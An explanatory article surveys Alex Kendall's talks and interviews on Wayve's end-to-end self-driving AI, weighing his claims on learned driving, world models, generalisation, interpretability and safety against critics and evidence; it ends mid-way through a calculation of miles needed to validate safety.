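# Alex Kendall's talks, interviews and podcasts on self-driving AI

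## Where Kendall has spoken, and to whom

Alex Kendall is a New Zealand-born engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software. According to the University of Cambridge, he took his doctorate there in computer vision and robotics under Roberto Cipolla and held a research fellowship at Trinity College. His *Brief Bio* lists a 2018 prize for the best British doctoral thesis in computer vision. Wayve dates from 2017, when Kendall was writing up that thesis while raising a first round of investment, as he recalled in *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm.

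Wayve licenses its AI Driver to carmakers and fleet operators rather than making cars itself. Nissan plans to put it in a people-mover van in Japan during the year ending March 2028, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal. Popa (2026) reported in September, in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, that Mercedes-Benz will put it in production cars within two years, as driving assistance rather than autonomy. Since 3 September 2026, Londoners who book certain Uber rides may get a Wayve car, under a service that Wayve (2026) describes as "supervised".

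### The basic terms, on one street

Much of the vocabulary in Kendall's talks describes whether engineers write out how a car should drive or train a neural network to do it from examples. Either approach has to handle situations such as a double-parked delivery van blocking one lane of a narrow two-way street while a cyclist comes the other way.

A modular system handles the van in stages. Perception software detects it using cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Other software works out where the van is in the lane by comparing those readings with an HD map, a centimetre-scale map of lanes, signs and kerbs that the company prepared before the car drove there. A prediction module estimates where the cyclist will be in a few seconds. The planner then applies rules that people wrote, such as how long a vehicle must stand still before it counts as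 parked rather than queueing, when the car may cross the centre line, and how wide a gap it needs. A control module turns the chosen path into steering and braking. If the car sits behind the van for five minutes, an engineer can look for the stage that went wrong. Kendall calls this design AV 1.0 (AV stands for autonomous vehicle).

In end-to-end learning, a design Kendall calls AV 2.0, one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions, with no hand-written steps between. The code contains no rule for double-parked vans. Training adjusts the network's internal settings little by little over a very large number of driving examples, some of which include drivers edging out around an obstacle, and on the street the network produces a similar manoeuvre. It chooses the speed and lane through the same process. "None of this is hand-programmed", Kendall told a Fortune editor during a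 ride in 2024, a remark Mollman (2025) reprinted in *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot can*. When the car misjudges the gap, however, an engineer has no rule to look up.

Some self-driving systems combine learned and hand-built parts. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall acknowledged that established developers also use deep learning inside their modules, but said they keep hand-built connections between them and still rely on HD maps. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the Alphabet company with paid robotaxi services in about a dozen cities, now uses end-to-end AI together with rules and maps.

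The levels of automation describe what the human has to do while the car passes the van, not how the software is designed. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and is responsible. At Level 3, eyes-off driving, the person may look away in set conditions but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4, the car drives within set limits and needs no human fallback. Kendall occasionally speaks of Level 5, which removes the limits. In a supervised ride, such as those in London, a trained human sits at the wheel, ready to intervene.

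### Research talks

Kendall was giving talks on perception before he had a company. In 2016 he gave a talk called "Learning to see" at Cambridge and at Google's research arm in California, and in 2017 he lectured at three British universities on geometry and uncertainty in deep learning. The venture firm Balderton, which led Wayve's first large funding round in 2019, first met him in 2015 to discuss a paper on judging depth with a single camera.

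Kendall had turned to driving by June 2019, when he gave two workshop keynotes at CVPR, the main annual computer vision conference. One was on autonomous driving and the other on uncertainty and robustness, that is, how a network can signal when its output is unreliable. The programme of the following year's workshop, *Scalability in Autonomous Driving*, lists him with two direct competitors, Andrej Karpathy of Tesla and Raquel Urtasun, then at Uber's self-driving unit. Waymo, another competitor, co-organised the workshop. The organisers wanted to discuss how a system could adapt to different geographies, weather and driving norms, which has been Kendall's theme ever since.

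Others were also working on learned driving. At another workshop in 2020, Kendall spoke on "End-to-End Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving". The programme page, *Speakers and Talks*, also lists a talk by Urs Muller of the chip maker NVIDIA on PilotNet, a single network that turned camera pixels into a driving path without lidar or HD maps. Muller's team had first demonstrated it in 2016, a year before Wayve existed. By 2023 CVPR had a workshop on end-to-end driving, where Kendall gave a keynote, *Do 2023's AI Breakthroughs Apply to AVs too*. Its abstract is blank, so the title suggests what he was asked to address but gives little indication of his answer.

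### Industry stages

With industry audiences, Kendall talked less about how the network learns and more about what a carmaker could do with it. At GTC 2024, NVIDIA's developer conference, he gave a featured session on how language models would change the experience of riding in a self-driving car, and sat on a panel with Urtasun and executives from Jaguar Land Rover and NVIDIA. Jensen Huang gave the main keynote that year, according to NVIDIA's *Automotive at GTC* (2024). Kendall returned in 2026, but NVIDIA's *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026* (2026) gives only his name and job.

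Kendall spoke on the main stage at the Munich motor show in 2025, to an audience of carmakers. The organisers' summary, IAA MOBILITY's *The Future of AI Driving* (2025), is mostly about scale, describing cars that need no maps and a system that learned to drive in Japan within months. The Sequoia Capital transcript has the fullest surviving version of this pitch. In it, Kendall said the cameras, radar and front lidar that manufacturers now favour cost under $2,000 a car, and compared the 90 million cars the world builds each year with the couple of million that Tesla makes. He also said carmakers had taught him to care about brand, including whether a car's driving style suits its make.

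At London Tech Week in June 2024, a month after Wayve had raised $1 billion, Kendall told the audience that the company's headquarters would stay in London, as UKTN's *Wayve CEO* (2024) reported. He was scheduled to return in June 2026 to discuss public trust and Britain's leadership in transport, according to London Tech Week's agenda, *From UK Innovation to Global Roads* (2026).

### Interviews and podcasts

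The long interviews cover a wider range of topics, often related to the host's own business. Rene Haas, who runs Arm, asked how much computing power a car needs. Kendall said that about 200 trillion operations per second would be enough for hands-off driver assistance anywhere in the world, but that it was not yet clear whether this would be enough for eyes-off driving. He spent most of the rest of the episode on company history, describing how he built a prototype in a garage, worked from midnight to midday in New Zealand during the pandemic to keep London hours, and lost sight of the details as the staff grew to 550.

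The two hosts from Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, asked about the route to market, the supply of data and hiring. Journalists have pressed more on trust and on Elon Musk. Prakash (2023) interviewed Kendall for the Fortune article *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* as Wayve was introducing LINGO-1, a model that explains driving decisions in ordinary language. A month later he told Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, that Tesla's switch to end-to-end learning was "vindicating". Mollman recounts that on stage at a Fortune conference in May 2025, Kendall used the milder word "gratifying" and talked about humility.

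The table lists the main appearances since 2019.

| Date | Host or event | Title or subject | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | CVPR workshops | Two keynotes: autonomous driving; uncertainty and robustness | Researchers | Slides |
| June 2020 | CVPR workshop | Scalability in autonomous driving | Researchers, rival developers | Video |
| 2020 | Research workshop | End-to-End Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving | Researchers | Listing |
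| June 2021 | CVPR workshop | Keynote on autonomous driving | Researchers | Listing |
| 2022 | The Robot Brains Podcast | Interview with Pieter Abbeel | AI specialists | Audio |
| 2023 | CVPR workshop | Do 2023's AI Breakthroughs Apply to AVs too? | Researchers | Listing |
| October 2023 | Sifted podcast | Public trust, embodied AI, Musk | Start-ups and investors | Audio |
| December 2023 | NVIDIA AI Podcast | AV 2.0 | Developers | Audio, written summary |
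| March 2024 | NVIDIA GTC | Featured session and panel | Developers, car industry | Video |
| November 2024 | Cambridge engineering department | The Road to Embodied AI | University and alumni | Video |
| 6 May 2025 | Fortune Brainstorm AI | On-stage interview | Business | News report |
| 29 May 2025 | Arm, Tech Unheard | Founding and running Wayve | Technology business | Transcript |
| September 2025 | IAA Mobility, Munich | The Future of AI Driving | Carmakers | Video |
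| 18 November 2025 | Sequoia, Training Data | How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0 | Investors, founders | Transcript |
| 2026 | NVIDIA GTC | No title given | Developers | Speaker list |
| 15 April 2026 | Gradient Dissent | Why carmakers and Uber chose Wayve | AI developers | Audio |
| 9 June 2026 | London Tech Week | From UK Innovation to Global Roads | Business | Listing |
| 1 July 2026 | Reuters | Interview during a Bay Area drive | General | News report |
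| September 2026 | Bloomberg Tech | The London launch with Uber | Investors | Broadcast description |

"Embodied AI", which recurs in these titles, means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car or robot.

A few items are not in the table. The Autonocast's *Alex Kendall of Wayve*, an audio episode of a podcast on automated driving, covers Kendall's market strategy and philosophy of safety. Bloomberg's *Wayve CEO Talks Billion-Dollar AI Funding Round* has no date, and Wayve closed rounds of that size in both 2024 and 2026, so it could be about either.

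### Hosts with money in Wayve

Several hosts had, or later acquired, a financial reason to want Kendall's account to be right. NVIDIA is the clearest case. Yee discloses in *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars* that Wayve belonged to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups when the company's podcast interviewed Kendall. NVIDIA joined a Wayve funding round of more than $1 billion two months after the GTC session of March 2024, and it took part again in the $1.2 billion round that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (2026) announced in February 2026. NVIDIA is also a supplier, and Kendall told Sequoia's hosts that Wayve's next development car would run on an NVIDIA chip.

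Arm took longer to invest in Wayve, joining a $60 million addition to its funding eleven months after the episode (Awan, 2026, *AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures invest US$60m in Wayve*). Arm's podcast page already mentioned a technology partnership, and Haas ended the episode by saying the car "will have Arm inside, so we both win". SoftBank, Arm's majority owner, had led Wayve's 2024 round.

Balderton's announcement of the 2022 funding round lists Pieter Abbeel, the roboticist behind The Robot Brains Podcast, and Richard Branson, who interviewed Kendall in 2021, as investors, without giving the dates of their investments. Sequoia is not among the lead or new investors that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan named in 2026, but a venture firm is hardly a neutral interviewer of a founder. Three customers, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, also invested in the 2026 round, according to City AM's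 *Wayve raises $1.2bn as self-driving firm gears up for robotaxi launch*, so their praise for the system is partly praise for their own investment.

These circumstances affected what people asked Kendall next, though they don't make what he said false. The hosts in the Arm and Sequoia transcripts had both ridden in his cars and liked them, and neither conversation includes an outside critic. Reuters asked Waymo, two academics and Nissan's technology chief about his claims. The Nissan chief called the system the "most advanced" and also said it was hard to see how it makes decisions.

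### How far to trust the wording

The two transcripts are the best evidence of Kendall's own words, though they contain errors. Arm's has "tang coded" where he must have said "hand-coded", and gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun's name as "Jan Lacoon". Hosts' summaries need more caution. Sequoia's says that Wayve's AI adapts to new environments "in weeks rather than years", but in the conversation below it, Kendall's main example is a Nissan car in Tokyo, where four months passed between the first drive and the first press rides. The Munich summary describes the Japanese work as "zero-shot generalisation", which means coping with a new place without any training on it, but then says the system learned to drive there in months.

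Publication dates can also be slightly misleading. Metacast's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* (2025) dates the Sequoia episode to 18 November, but in it Kendall mentions an event "a couple of weeks ago in September", so he probably spoke in late September or October. The July 2026 Reuters article likewise draws on a drive from "earlier this year".

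## Kendall's case for learned driving

### The 2019 argument

A driving system needs an internal description of the scene, called a representation, before it can choose what to do. Kendall (2019) argued in *Representation Learning for Driving*, the slides for one of his CVPR keynotes that June, that people cannot write down everything this description should contain. He listed the usual ingredients of a modular system, including detected objects, an HD map, predictions about other road users, and separate detectors for turn signals and traffic signs, and ended the list with an ellipsis. On the next slide he wrote, "We can't enumerate the information we need for every last edge case".

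An edge case is a rare situation that the designers did not plan for. Kendall described one in Sequoia Capital's podcast six years later. On the drive before the recording, the car had come across a road worker at a pedestrian crossing who was unrolling something like a carpet and did not intend to step out. A planner that received only the label "pedestrian" and a position would probably have waited.

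In the slides, Kendall gave four requirements for a good representation:

1. It has to encode the information that engineers already believe is necessary. For driving, that means what things are, how they move and where they are in space. Kendall added that this would not be sufficient.
2. Training should also optimise it for the final task, so that mistakes in driving change the description itself.
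3. The sensors must be able to pick up whatever the decision depends on.
4. It should have a high ratio of signal to noise, which means compressing the camera image and discarding details that don't matter to driving.

The first requirement leaves many decisions to engineers, so the 2019 recipe did not fully match the slogan of one network with nothing hand-written inside. The second is the main break with modular design, in which a team can improve an object detector for years without learning whether the car drives better. Kendall noted that most scores on KITTI, a standard set of vision tests for driving, were already above 90 per cent, and asked whether raising them further would help.

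He ended with a two-by-two comparison:

| | Constrained setting | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | People can list all scenarios and prove safety analytically, but complexity is limited | Nobody can identify every edge case; too complex for guarantees; enormous engineering effort |
| Machine learning | A demo takes little effort, but the representation is brittle and performance has no guarantee | Improves with data and scale; representations generalise; statistics provide the validation |

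Kendall conceded that hand-written rules are the better choice on a closed site with known traffic. An impressive demo of learned driving there proves little. His case depends on learned driving working on open roads, which in 2019 was mostly a forecast. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet there, but that doesn't show that a network trained on a finite set of examples will cope with the situations left out.

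Kendall wrote that ten years and billions of dollars had failed to solve self-driving even in a constrained place like Phoenix, Arizona. Reuters reported that Waymo has since expanded to about a dozen cities, which weakens this piece of his evidence. Because Waymo's system now includes end-to-end learning, the expansion undermines Kendall's pessimism about rivals more than his case for learning.

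### The simulation experiment

To show that a learned representation could work on a real road, Kendall presented an experiment from a paper he co-authored, *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (Bewley, Rigley et al., 2018). He and his colleagues trained a network to follow a lane using steering examples that came only from a simulator.

Simulated examples are easy to produce, but a network trained on computer graphics usually fails on real camera images. The team's simulator looked more like a cartoon than a photograph. It generated winding roads at random, and an autopilot steered along them using the car's exact distance from the lane centre. The researchers added random disturbances to push the car off line, so the data included plenty of recoveries. This produced about 60,000 images, each with the autopilot's steering command. They also collected about 58,000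 images from a real road, which had no steering commands and were not paired with the simulated images.

The network had to learn what simulated and real images have in common. One encoder, Eₛ, compresses a simulated image into numbers, and another, Eᵣ, does the same for a real image. Both encoders share a latent space, so a left-hand bend should produce similar numbers whether the image is simulated or real. Two generators, Gₛ and Gᵣ, turn the numbers back into simulated and real-looking images, respectively. A controller, C, turns the numbers into a steering command. It trains on the output of Eₛ and uses the output of Eᵣ on the road.

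Several penalties, which the training process adds up and reduces together, hold the space in common. One applies when an encoder and its generator fail to reproduce the original image. Another applies to a round trip: a simulated image X, converted to a real-looking one and back, should return as X, or

Gₛ(Eᵣ(Gᵣ(Eₛ(X)))) ≈ X.

A third compares the controller's steering with the autopilot's. Others push the converted pictures to resemble pictures from the other set while keeping their original content.

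The researchers then tested the network in a car against five simpler methods. The steering errors in the last column come from recorded road images. They use a scale where full lock is 1, and gentle and sharp bends are weighted equally.

| Method | Distance per intervention | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 23 m | 0.093 |
| Train in simulation, use unchanged | 9 m | 0.272 |
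| Convert real images to simulated style, then steer | 10 m | 0.234 |
| Train the controller on simulated images converted to real style | 28 m | 0.045 |
| Align the two sets of features, without converting images | 15 m | 0.071 |
| Shared latent space, trained jointly with steering | None needed in over 3,000 m | 0.087 |

The gap is large, although the team ran each weaker method for only one lap. Another test directly supports Kendall's second requirement. When the researchers kept steering errors from influencing the encoders, the error on real images rose by about half.

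The last column suggests that a driving network is hard to judge without driving it. The method with the smallest error on recorded images managed only 28 metres, while the one that drove successfully scored barely better than holding the wheel straight. Bewley and colleagues concluded that such offline scores poorly predicted performance on the road, which matters for some of Wayve's later figures.

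The task was very easy. The road was a private, single-lane track 250 metres long, so driving 3 km took twelve laps. The car drove at 10 km/h with no other vehicles around, and the network controlled only the steering. It never had to give way, judge a gap or predict what a person would do. The unlabelled real images came from the same road, so the result shows transfer from simulation to a familiar place but is little evidence of transfer to unfamiliar ones.

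The team also tested the method on side streets in Cambridge in sun, cloud and rain, but only when the streets had no traffic, and did not report how far the car drove. The car could typically drive if and only if the image conversion succeeded. When the network converted a parked car into a stretch of footpath, the safety driver had to intervene. One of Kendall's slides lists more than 3 km of driving with the method "on public UK roads", but according to the paper and the poster reproduced a few slides later, the 3 km was on the private road.

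### From "not good enough" to dash cams

Kendall's early experiments used little data. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), he and his colleagues trained a car by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. A later system, trained on less than 40 hours of data from employees' driving, drove around the block in Cambridge and responded to traffic lights, according to the 2025 Ingenia interview *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

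Kendall told the 2019 audience that the type of data mattered more than the amount. "Off-policy / dash cam data is not good enough!" he wrote. Off-policy data records somebody else's driving, while on-policy data records the system's own driving, including its mistakes. Competent drivers hardly ever drift towards a kerb, so footage of them contains few examples of how to recover, and a network that copies them can make a small error without having learned to correct it. Letting a car make such errors on a real road would be dangerous, but in the simulator the researchers could push the virtual car off course as often as they liked.

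Kendall told Sequoia Capital's hosts that by 2025 Wayve was collecting data from dash cams, fleets, carmakers and robot operators, and that the total soon reaches tens or hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Ingenia reported that Asda, Ocado and DPD delivery vans supply some of the data, but much still comes from Wayve's own chauffeurs and safety drivers.

This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. Kendall had called dash-cam footage inadequate, which is compatible with using it alongside better data, and Wayve still records its own system driving. He also still talks about a curriculum, in which Wayve's software groups similar recordings, picks out unusual ones and finds situations where the system does badly, and the company then concentrates training on those. But in 2019 he presented control over data collection as the advantage, and in 2025 he gave more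 weight to diversity, much of which comes from vehicles Wayve doesn't control. He has not explained publicly how much the dash-cam footage contributes, or which of his earlier objections better training methods have resolved.

### World models and blind turns

Kendall's other answer to the shortage of rare events is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop. Wayve put its first one on the road in 2018. It had 100,000 adjustable parameters and simulated a tiny picture of the road ahead.

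As Packt Hub described the method at the time, one network compressed each camera image into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code from the current one and the driving action. Wayve's engineers could then train a driving policy on a server, using sequences the model generated, without moving the car. Nobody had to design the scenarios by hand, as programmers do for a conventional simulator. The recordings all came from sunny weather in Cambridge, but the car also managed to drive in rain. However, a policy trained this way also inherits the model's prediction errors.

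In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado, Kendall and colleagues trained the world model and the driving policy together from recordings of expert driving, and tested the result in a simulator. The GAIA series, which followed, generates realistic video. The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles* reported in 2023 that the first version had grown from one billion to nine billion parameters within months. That version learned from 4,700 hours of London driving. *GAIA-2* (2025) added several camera views at once and let engineers edit part of a scene or continue it from past footage.

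Kendall told NVIDIA staff in 2023 that such a model could combine snow with crowds of pedestrians into a scene no car had recorded. He told Sequoia's hosts that synthetic data does not replace real data but "recombines it and magnifies it". A model that works this way can only recombine what its training data contains in some form.

Kendall also made the stronger claim that world models give the car a form of reasoning. On the drive before the interview, the car came to a turn where its view was blocked. It edged forward until its cameras could see clearly, then completed the turn. He said that in London fog, the cars slow down to suit the visibility. He called this "emergent behavior", meaning that no engineer wrote a rule for it, and attributed it to training with a world model.

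It is plausible that nobody programmed the nudge, since the system is end-to-end, but it is harder to establish that the world model produced it. Human drivers also creep forward at blind turns, and Wayve trains on a great deal of human driving, so imitation alone could produce the same manoeuvre. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks trained with and without the world model, and Kendall offered no such comparison. His emphasis has shifted since 2019, when he described choosing actions in driving as "quite easy" compared with games such as Go, and seeing as the hard part. In 2025 he put far more weight on predicting what other people on the road would do.

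Wayve has meanwhile been developing GAIA as a testing tool. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reported that the third version has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and ten times the training data. Engineers can use it to turn an ordinary recording into a near-collision, or to replay a scene as another car's cameras would capture it. Wayve says its simulated tests closely match real driving, and a government-funded project with the University of Warwick is studying whether safety assessors can rely on such models. Kendall himself listed a simulator that "closes the real-world gap at scale" among the research problems still to solve.

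World models are no longer unique to Wayve's side of the argument. Waymo (2026) uses one to generate rare scenes for its own driving system, including long sequences generated with less computation.

### Language

When his team proposed adding language in 2021, Kendall at first resisted, saying that a start-up had to focus, but they persuaded him, and the work led to the LINGO models. He gave Sequoia's hosts three reasons for it. Text adds information that images alone lack, which improves the representation. Passengers could ask the car to drive in a certain way. Engineers and regulators could also question the system about its decisions, though its answers may not reflect the real causes, which matters if they are used as safety evidence. The demonstrations he described ran on computers outside the car because the chips in current production vehicles were too small.

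### How far the model generalises

Kendall's commercial case depends on generalisation. Wayve trains one large base model on data from all the fleets it works with, then specialises it for each vehicle's sensors and chip. He said the base model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the cost, time and effort. He argued that a separate network for every customer would overload the company.

Wayve's cars drove in over 500 cities in 2025. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90, which the company visited in 90 days using one model without retraining it between cities. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours with a human supervising, about half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62 per cent of these cities, but the company had some data from partners for 47 per cent, and only 14 per cent, or about 13 cities, were absent from its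 training data. In the funding announcement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, Wayve called its 500 cities "zero-shot", meaning that it had not tuned the model to each city, which does not rule out having data from there.

The tour is evidence that Wayve's system can drive in many places. A system that needed an HD map would have required months of preparation for each stop. But Wayve did not publish how often the supervisors intervened, so we learn little about how reliably it drove.

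Kendall said that Wayve needed "hundreds of hours" of American data to come within 10 per cent of its best performance, and exponentially less in each later market. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the fullest account of the results behind this. Wayve first ran its British-trained model unchanged in the United States, where it performed worse than in Britain. With 100 hours of American data, performance improved fivefold. Another 400 hours brought the improvement to 40-fold, all within eight weeks. EV Magazine described the result as parity with Britain, while James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, wrote that performance was "approaching" parity.

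Neither account gives the starting point or the unit. If the measure were distance between interventions, a 40-fold gain could take a car from half a kilometre to 20, or from 10 kilometres to 400, which would be very different products. The same problem affects the claim that 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle improved performance eightfold.

In Germany, the untuned model did three times better than the untuned model had in America. Kendall attributes this to the model having already learned to drive on the right. Wayve also found that models trained on both British and American data had lower prediction error in all three countries than models trained on less varied data. This comparison is cleaner because it varies the data while measuring the same thing. However, prediction error is measured offline, and Bewley and colleagues found that offline measures of this kind are a weak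 guide to actual driving.

Wayve's next test was Japan, where, in Kendall's example, a Nissan was ready for press rides within four months. According to EVMagz, performance there doubled within a month, with local recordings making up 1 per cent of the training data. After three months, with that share at 2 per cent, Wayve had one model for all its markets and reported gains of 275 per cent in Japan, 210 per cent in the United States, 190 per cent in Germany and 150 per cent in Britain. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) specified that the company measured the doubling on an internal metric.

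Wayve's published figures therefore support the direction of Kendall's claim, but they don't establish "exponentially less". The American figure is in hours, while the Japanese one is a share of an undisclosed total, and 1 per cent of a dataset measured in petabytes could be a lot of driving. Japan, like Britain, drives on the left, which may have made part of the adaptation easier.

Kendall said that safety and smoothness were almost uniform across countries, but that what he called utility was harder to transfer. Utility included navigation, reading signs in a new language and following local rules. For example, a car that had learned to turn right at a red light in America had to learn not to in Germany.

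### Tesla's switch

The endorsement Kendall has mentioned most publicly is that of a competitor, Tesla, which announced in 2023 that it was switching to an approach similar to Wayve's. Kendall called the switch vindicating. He recalled meeting Elon Musk a couple of years earlier, when Musk "didn't believe end-to-end learning was going to work", as Mollman recounts. At the time, Tesla used separate modules for perception, planning and control. The switch is not in doubt, but the account of the meeting comes only from Kendall.

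Tesla had an existing system and a large fleet, and gave up much of its earlier work because it expected a learned network to drive better. That decision gives some support to Kendall's 2017 bet on learned driving. He didn't originate the idea, and his own 2019 slides traced end-to-end driving back to ALVINN, a 1989 research system. When Sequoia's hosts asked whether Tesla's new software had changed minds in the industry, he mainly credited large language models.

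Many developers now use some end-to-end learning, Reuters reports, but Waymo adds rules and maps that it considers necessary for safety. Kendall told Sequoia's hosts that such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds". Tesla's switch does not settle that disagreement, since a company can adopt a method because it is cheaper to improve, or better at assisting a human driver, before anyone has shown that it is safe without one. Three years after the switch, The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reported that Tesla had just put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in Austin, at a launch closed to the press and public. Wayve's London rides still have a trained human at the wheel.

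## Safety: what Kendall claims and what critics answer

Before Wayve can remove the human from its London cars, it has to persuade regulators, carmakers and passengers that a network nobody programmed rule by rule is safe. Kendall told Sequoia Capital's hosts that in hundreds of early meetings, people objected that his approach was unsafe or that nobody could understand what it was doing.

### Looking inside the network

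Interpretability and verification made up one of the three parts of Kendall's 2019 keynote. One of his tools was a saliency mask, which marks the parts of a camera image that matter to the driving decision. A second network, m, learns to draw a mask for each image x that the driving network, f, receives. Training makes this total as small as possible:

L = λ₁|m(x)| + λ₂|∇m(x)| + λ₃L_f(f(x∗m(x))) + λ₄[L_f(f(x∗(1 − m(x))))]^(−λ₅)

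L_f measures the driving error, the operator ∗ covers the unmarked parts of the image with noise, and the λs set how much each term counts.

- The first term penalises large masks, so the second network can't simply mark everything.
- The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which produces smooth patches instead of speckle.
- The third is the driving error when the network sees only the marked parts. If the mask has caught everything relevant, the car should still drive well.
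- The fourth reverses the mask, so that the network sees only what the mask left out and should drive badly. The negative power makes this term small when the error is large.

On the street with the double-parked van, a good mask might cover the van and the cyclist but not the shopfronts. An engineer would learn that the network wasn't steering by the shopfronts, but not whether the car waited because of the cyclist or the van. Another weakness of the method is technical. The network may do badly on images half covered in noise simply because they look unlike anything in ordinary driving.

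Kendall also showed a decoder that learned to read traffic-light signals, depth and object types from the driving network's internal state. If a decoder can recover a red light, the network contains that information, but the car may still have stopped because the vehicle in front braked. To find out, engineers would have to change only the traffic-light information inside the network and see whether the car still stopped. The slides don't include such a test.

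By 2025 Kendall was more confident in the tools for interpreting end-to-end models and more dismissive of the demand for strict interpretability. He told Sequoia's hosts that it was "probably reasonable" to call end-to-end learning uninterpretable five or ten years earlier, a period that includes his own keynote, but that this was no longer true. He also called it "naive" to expect to trace each outcome of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code or a single cause.

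Kendall has a point about the single line of code, because even in a modular system a bad decision can come from several small errors in different modules. But critics can ask for much less than tracing a decision to one line. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", and Claims Journal reports that his team is still assessing the system. Nissan is both an investor in Wayve and a customer, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

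### Spoken explanations

Kendall's newer answer is to let people question the car in ordinary language. When Wayve released LINGO-1 in 2023, he called its abilities "mind-blowing", while Fortune reported that it was about 60 per cent as accurate as a human.

Higher accuracy would not show that such explanations give the car's actual reasons. Suppose the car stops behind the van and reports that it is waiting for the cyclist. There is a cyclist, and a human driver would have given the same answer, so a grader would mark it correct. But the car may have stopped because of the van's brake lights. A model that has learned how people talk about driving can describe the scene correctly and still be wrong about why the car stopped.

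Engineers could check the explanation by removing the cyclist from a simulated version of the scene, leaving the van where it is and running the driving network again. If the car still waits, the explanation was wrong. Wayve has a suitable tool in its GAIA-2 world model, which can edit part of a scene, but Kendall described no such test when he suggested to Sequoia's hosts that regulators might converse with the system. Without such a test, spoken explanations may help engineers find faults, but they are weak evidence for a safety case, the structured argument a developer makes that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

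### Rules around the network

Many developers would accept a network they can't fully understand if something else could stop it from doing harm. Kendall told Sequoia's hosts that he still meets people who want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints". He said that mixing rules with learning often adds cost and complexity or combines the worst of both. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, whereas human drivers become more cautious when they don't know what comes next.

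How convincing this is depends on the rule. If programmers forbid the car to cross the centre line, it will be stuck behind the double-parked van until the van moves, and every exception they add will need exceptions of its own. A rule against moving into the space the cyclist is about to occupy is much less likely to need exceptions, because it is meant to prevent a collision rather than enforce a driving convention.

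Waymo uses both kinds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of onboard software that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers it "non-negotiable" for Level 4, and told Reuters that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

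Waymo's system differs somewhat from the hybrid that Kendall criticises, however. Waymo calls the checking layer itself "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its main model end to end, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which other software can check. Kendall's traffic-light decoder extracted similar information for engineers to inspect, whereas Waymo uses such information while the car is driving.

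A checker can catch the driving model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. If both miss a cyclist, the checker will approve the path. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but the same part of its model generates the car's paths and some of the signals used to validate them, so the model and the checker could fail together.

Kendall doesn't think training alone is enough either. He told Sequoia's hosts that Wayve "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away" and that the architecture has to be "safe by design". He meant that it should remain end-to-end but also be functionally safe, which in car engineering means that hardware or software faults do not create unreasonable danger. He also meant that Wayve should be able to build a safety case for how the system behaves.

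The most concrete public detail of this design is in the Reuters article, which reports that Wayve's driving engine "produces a safety map of unfolding traffic situations" and identifies safe paths. Because the engine itself produces the map, a separate, hand-written veto is less likely, but Reuters doesn't say what happens when the network selects an unsafe path. If the car can still take that path, the map is only advisory and may share the network's mistakes. If the map rules the path out, Wayve has something close to Waymo's backstop, though a learned one. Kendall's objection to hard constraints is difficult to assess without knowing which is the case.

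Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." His university works with Wayve on methods for generating test scenarios, designing safe architectures, evaluating models and validating simulators, according to *Wayve and WMG launch DriveSafeAI microsite to support AI in autonomous driving* (Gopal, 2024). Phil Koopman, an autonomous-technology specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also declined to say which approach is better, calling Wayve's way of handling unusual situations one of several that may succeed.

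### How many miles would be enough

If neither design is safer in principle, the evidence has to come from how the cars perform. In 2019 Kendall proposed that developers of learned systems "validate with statistical evidence" instead of testing each component.

For deaths, the amount of evidence required is enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to demonstrate their reliability. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a self-driving system were exactly this dangerous, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be

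(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

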